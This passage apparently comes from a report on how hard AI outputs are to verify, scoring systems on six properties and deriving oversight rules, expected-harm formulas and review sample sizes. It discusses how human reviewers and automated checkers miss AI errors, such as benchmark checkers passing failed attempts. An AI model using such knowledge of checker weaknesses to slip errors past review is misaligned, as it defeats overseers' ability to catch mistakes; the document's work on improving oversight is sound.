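The formula is part of a theoretical model, and it omits some of the most important difficulties. It works for applicants a lender rejects, because their outcomes never appear and the formula treats that infinite delay as infinite difficulty. But when a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, their deaths occur when expected and wrongly seem to confirm the prognosis, and the formula would count that check as easy.

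It also leaves out the length of the output. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that checking work grows in proportion to the number of decisions in a task. A better AI system reduces the work per decision, but an output twice as long still takes twice as much work, unless a machine can do the checking. Liang contrasts bug fixes and new algorithms that have tests with standard reports and frontier research that people have to review, although all four are mostly generated content.

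*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a clearer layout saves each of 1,000 readers ten minutes, it saves about 167 hours in total.

### Scoring tasks with a rubric

A rubric could turn such conditions into scores for particular tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models score 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations. Tasks that need a physical body got zero. The models scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

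- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- whether the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from case to case
- how few decisions it involves in sequence
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- whether software can do the task without a graphical interface
- whether the task produces something concrete to grade.

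The index is the average score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. It measures how easily AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so only some of the dimensions concern verification.

The same output can score very differently in different jobs. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative evidence and other people's views. A label such as "generated content" would not distinguish the two.

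Three models from different companies gave occupations very similar scores, with correlations of 0.965 to 0.971. But consistent scores aren't necessarily right. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which scored 19,265 tasks with a different rubric, also found close agreement between models, even though people's ratings of the same tasks varied so widely that no single score could count as correct.

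Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested whether their index predicts which tasks companies automate. The index correlates at 0.912 with an older measure of whether language models could save workers time, but at only 0.379 without physical tasks. Much of the agreement came from low scores on both measures for jobs such as dishwashing.

A similar index has matched real data better, although it measures something else: how much of each task people could hand over to an AI agent. In *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), these scores correlated with observed AI use at 0.69 across occupations and 0.86 across countries. Part of the country correlation may reflect wealth, since richer countries have more office work and probably use more AI for other reasons too. The result suggests that rubric scores can track real behaviour, but it doesn't show that they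 can predict how hard an output is to verify.

Averaging is a poor way to combine scores for oversight. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and full marks on the other seven dimensions would get 87.5 out of 100, even though hardly anyone could tell whether the result was right.

### Six properties to look for

These accounts, together with the evidence from measuring, predicting, recommending and generating systems, suggest six properties that make a system easier to verify:

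1. A reference answer exists, so someone can find out what the right output was.
2. The answer arrives soon enough to act on.
3. Acting on the output doesn't hide or change the answer.
4. A person has few parts to check, because the output is short or a machine checks most of it.
5. Qualified people agree on the standard.
6. The checker's errors are independent of the system's.

Wei's conditions cover agreement and speed. They also partly cover independence, because a checker that shares the system's mistakes won't measure quality well. Catalini and colleagues add the delay, and Liang adds the length. The property about acting on the output comes from the lender and the hospital. Wei also requires that a check can rank solutions, which matters for training but not for oversight, because a reviewer often needs to know only whether an output is good enough.

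The table scores an easy and a hard system of each output type on each property in the list. A score of 2 means the property holds, 1 means it partly holds, and 0 means it doesn't. The scores are illustrative judgments, not data.

| System | Output type | Answer exists | Arrives soon | Use doesn't distort it | Few parts | Agreed standard | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching with good records | Measurement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
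| Teacher effectiveness score | Measurement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hurricane position | Prediction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk of reoffending before trial | Prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fastest route | Recommendation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drug doses for sepsis | Recommendation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematical proof in Lean | Generated content | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
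| Report on a disputed treatment | Generated content | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proof gets 2 for few parts because people have to read only its statement. The route gets 1 for an existing answer because other drivers' times are only an estimate. The reoffending score gets 0 for independence because the facts it uses and the arrests that later count as reoffending both come from police records.

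The table deliberately includes one easy and one hard system for each output type, so it can't show how common each kind is. No one has shown that these six scores predict verification difficulty either. Researchers could test them by having people score a varied set of systems, then measuring the hours and delay involved in the best check for each system and the errors that remain afterward. The properties would be worth using if they predicted those results clearly better than output type did.

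Scoring a whole system can also be too coarse. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats verification difficulty as a property of a single claim. In its logic puzzles, the difficulty of rejecting a wrong answer is the smallest number of clues that together contradict it. Two clues may be enough to refute one wrong answer, while another to the same puzzle takes five.

### Using the properties to set oversight

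An organisation can use a low score to find ways to make checking easier. If no reference answer exists, the organisation can narrow the claim, as a school district does when it reports improvement on a test instead of a teacher's effectiveness. If answers arrive late, it can limit the number of cases until results come in. If acting on the output prevents anyone from learning whether it was right, the organisation can randomise some decisions where that is ethical. If an output has too many parts to check, it can shorten the output or have a machine check some of the parts. If the checker shares the system's weaknesses, the organisation can look for a different kind of checker.

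Disagreement about the standard is harder to fix. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that a checker cannot be perfectly accurate if it always gives the same verdict on the same output and people legitimately disagree about the right answer. If 70 of 100 qualified doctors accept a summary and 30 reject it, any verdict contradicts at least 30 of them. An organisation can choose a standard and disclose that choice, but adding reviewers won't remove the disagreement.

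Difficulty then has to be combined with the consequences of an error. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list verifiability alongside criticality, which is how bad a failure would be, as well as reversibility and autonomy. Flagging a database entry is easy to undo, for example, while deleting the database may not be. The earlier formula for expected harm can include this:

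expected harm = e × m × h × (1 − u)

As before, e is the error rate and m is the share of errors that the check misses. The new term, u, is the share of the harm h that people later undo. If a program that deletes duplicate patient records makes an error in 1% of deletions, the check misses a fifth of those errors, and each missed error does 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 1 unit per deletion. A backup that lets staff undo 90% of the harm reduces this to 0.1 units.

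But staff can restore a record only after they notice it is missing. Reversibility therefore helps less when a system is hard to verify, because errors can stay hidden until it is too late to undo the damage. If the system also acts alone, the organisation has to rely on testing before release and on finding errors afterwards.

The table is a starting point for setting oversight. Like the FDA's proposed grid, it has one axis for consequences, but its other axis is how hard the system is to verify rather than what the system does.

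| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Errors do little harm or people can undo them in time | Check a small random sample | Let people use it, but don't present the outputs as verified |
| Errors do serious, lasting harm | Check every output, by machine if possible | Require a trial first, limit what the system may do, or don't use it |

Greater autonomy is a reason to treat a borderline system as if its errors did more harm. Reviewers should sometimes examine the process as well as the output. In Doshi and Moore's example, AI-written code for an economic model might run without errors but contain wrong assumptions about how the market works.

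Having people review every output can make results worse if they can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. An AI system that is right 75% of the time produces three correct outputs for every wrong one, so reviewers improve its accuracy only if they correct wrong outputs at more than three times the rate at which they spoil correct ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials, and overriding its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

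An organisation should therefore measure how well its reviewers do. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, has teams set aside time for checking and record error rates, review times and how often reviewers accept wrong outputs. The teams use these records to decide how much autonomy to give a system, and can reduce it later.

### How many outputs to review

If reviewers can judge each output on its own, a random sample can show that errors are rare. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its discharge summaries contain a serious error. If 1% did, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the hospital needs to check 299 summaries and find no serious errors.

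That assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share q, the requirement becomes

(1 − 0.01q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Summaries needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 60% | 498 |
| 17% | 1,761 |

At ten minutes each, 299 summaries take about 50 hours to check, and 498 take about 83. The last row uses the catch rate of the Qwen model that rejected only 17% of a stronger model's wrong math answers. Automated checkers also need this correction. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the checkers built into several benchmarks with a newer one, and found that the built-in checkers passed more than 20% of the attempts that the newer one judged failures.

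The hospital can estimate q by planting errors, but the estimate will be uncertain. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the required sample size to 650. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

Good systems can fail this test. A program with serious errors in 0.5% of its summaries meets the hospital's target, but there is only a 22% chance that even a perfect reviewer would find no serious errors in 299 summaries. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one error, which would raise the required sample to 473 summaries.

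The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the patients the program will be used on, so the hospital needs a new sample if the program or the patients change. The calculation doesn't work for risk scores, which the hospital has to check by counting outcomes across a group. With 1,000 patients at a predicted risk of 20%, the count gives the group's true rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

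### What this approach costs

Scoring the six properties takes much more information than naming an output type. The scorer has to find out where the reference answers come from, who will see the outcomes and what people will do with the output. The scores can also change when the same product moves from one hospital to another.

*Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks from real-world use come without an automatic checker, and that writing one is slow and expensive. A task's instructions may not contain everything a checker needs. For example, an agent that issues refunds might have to ask the customer for confirmation first and file a report afterwards, but those rules could be in a company policy that the instructions don't mention. AI systems can write such checkers, though the AI-written checkers in this study erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

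Developers could reduce regulators' work by publishing what their own checks involve. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) proposes that benchmarks report, alongside accuracy, the resources needed for each of three steps: putting an output into a form that someone can check, running the check, and establishing that the check can be trusted. Buyers who have to verify outputs could then see when two equally accurate systems differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

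Until such information is common, regulators could reserve full assessments for the products that could do the most harm. In the earlier invented example, classifying a product by output type takes one hour and assessing how hard it is to verify takes 40. At those rates, fully assessing 1,000 products would take 40,000 hours, while classifying all of them and fully assessing only the 100 with the highest stakes would take 5,000.

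Output type is a reasonable first screen when errors do little harm, people can undo them, and someone can correct a wrong classification later. It also helps an official decide what to ask next. For a measuring system, the official can ask where the reference answers come from; for a predicting system, whose outcomes will be missing; and for a recommending system, whether anyone can run a randomised test. For a generating system, the most useful question is how much of each new output a machine can check.
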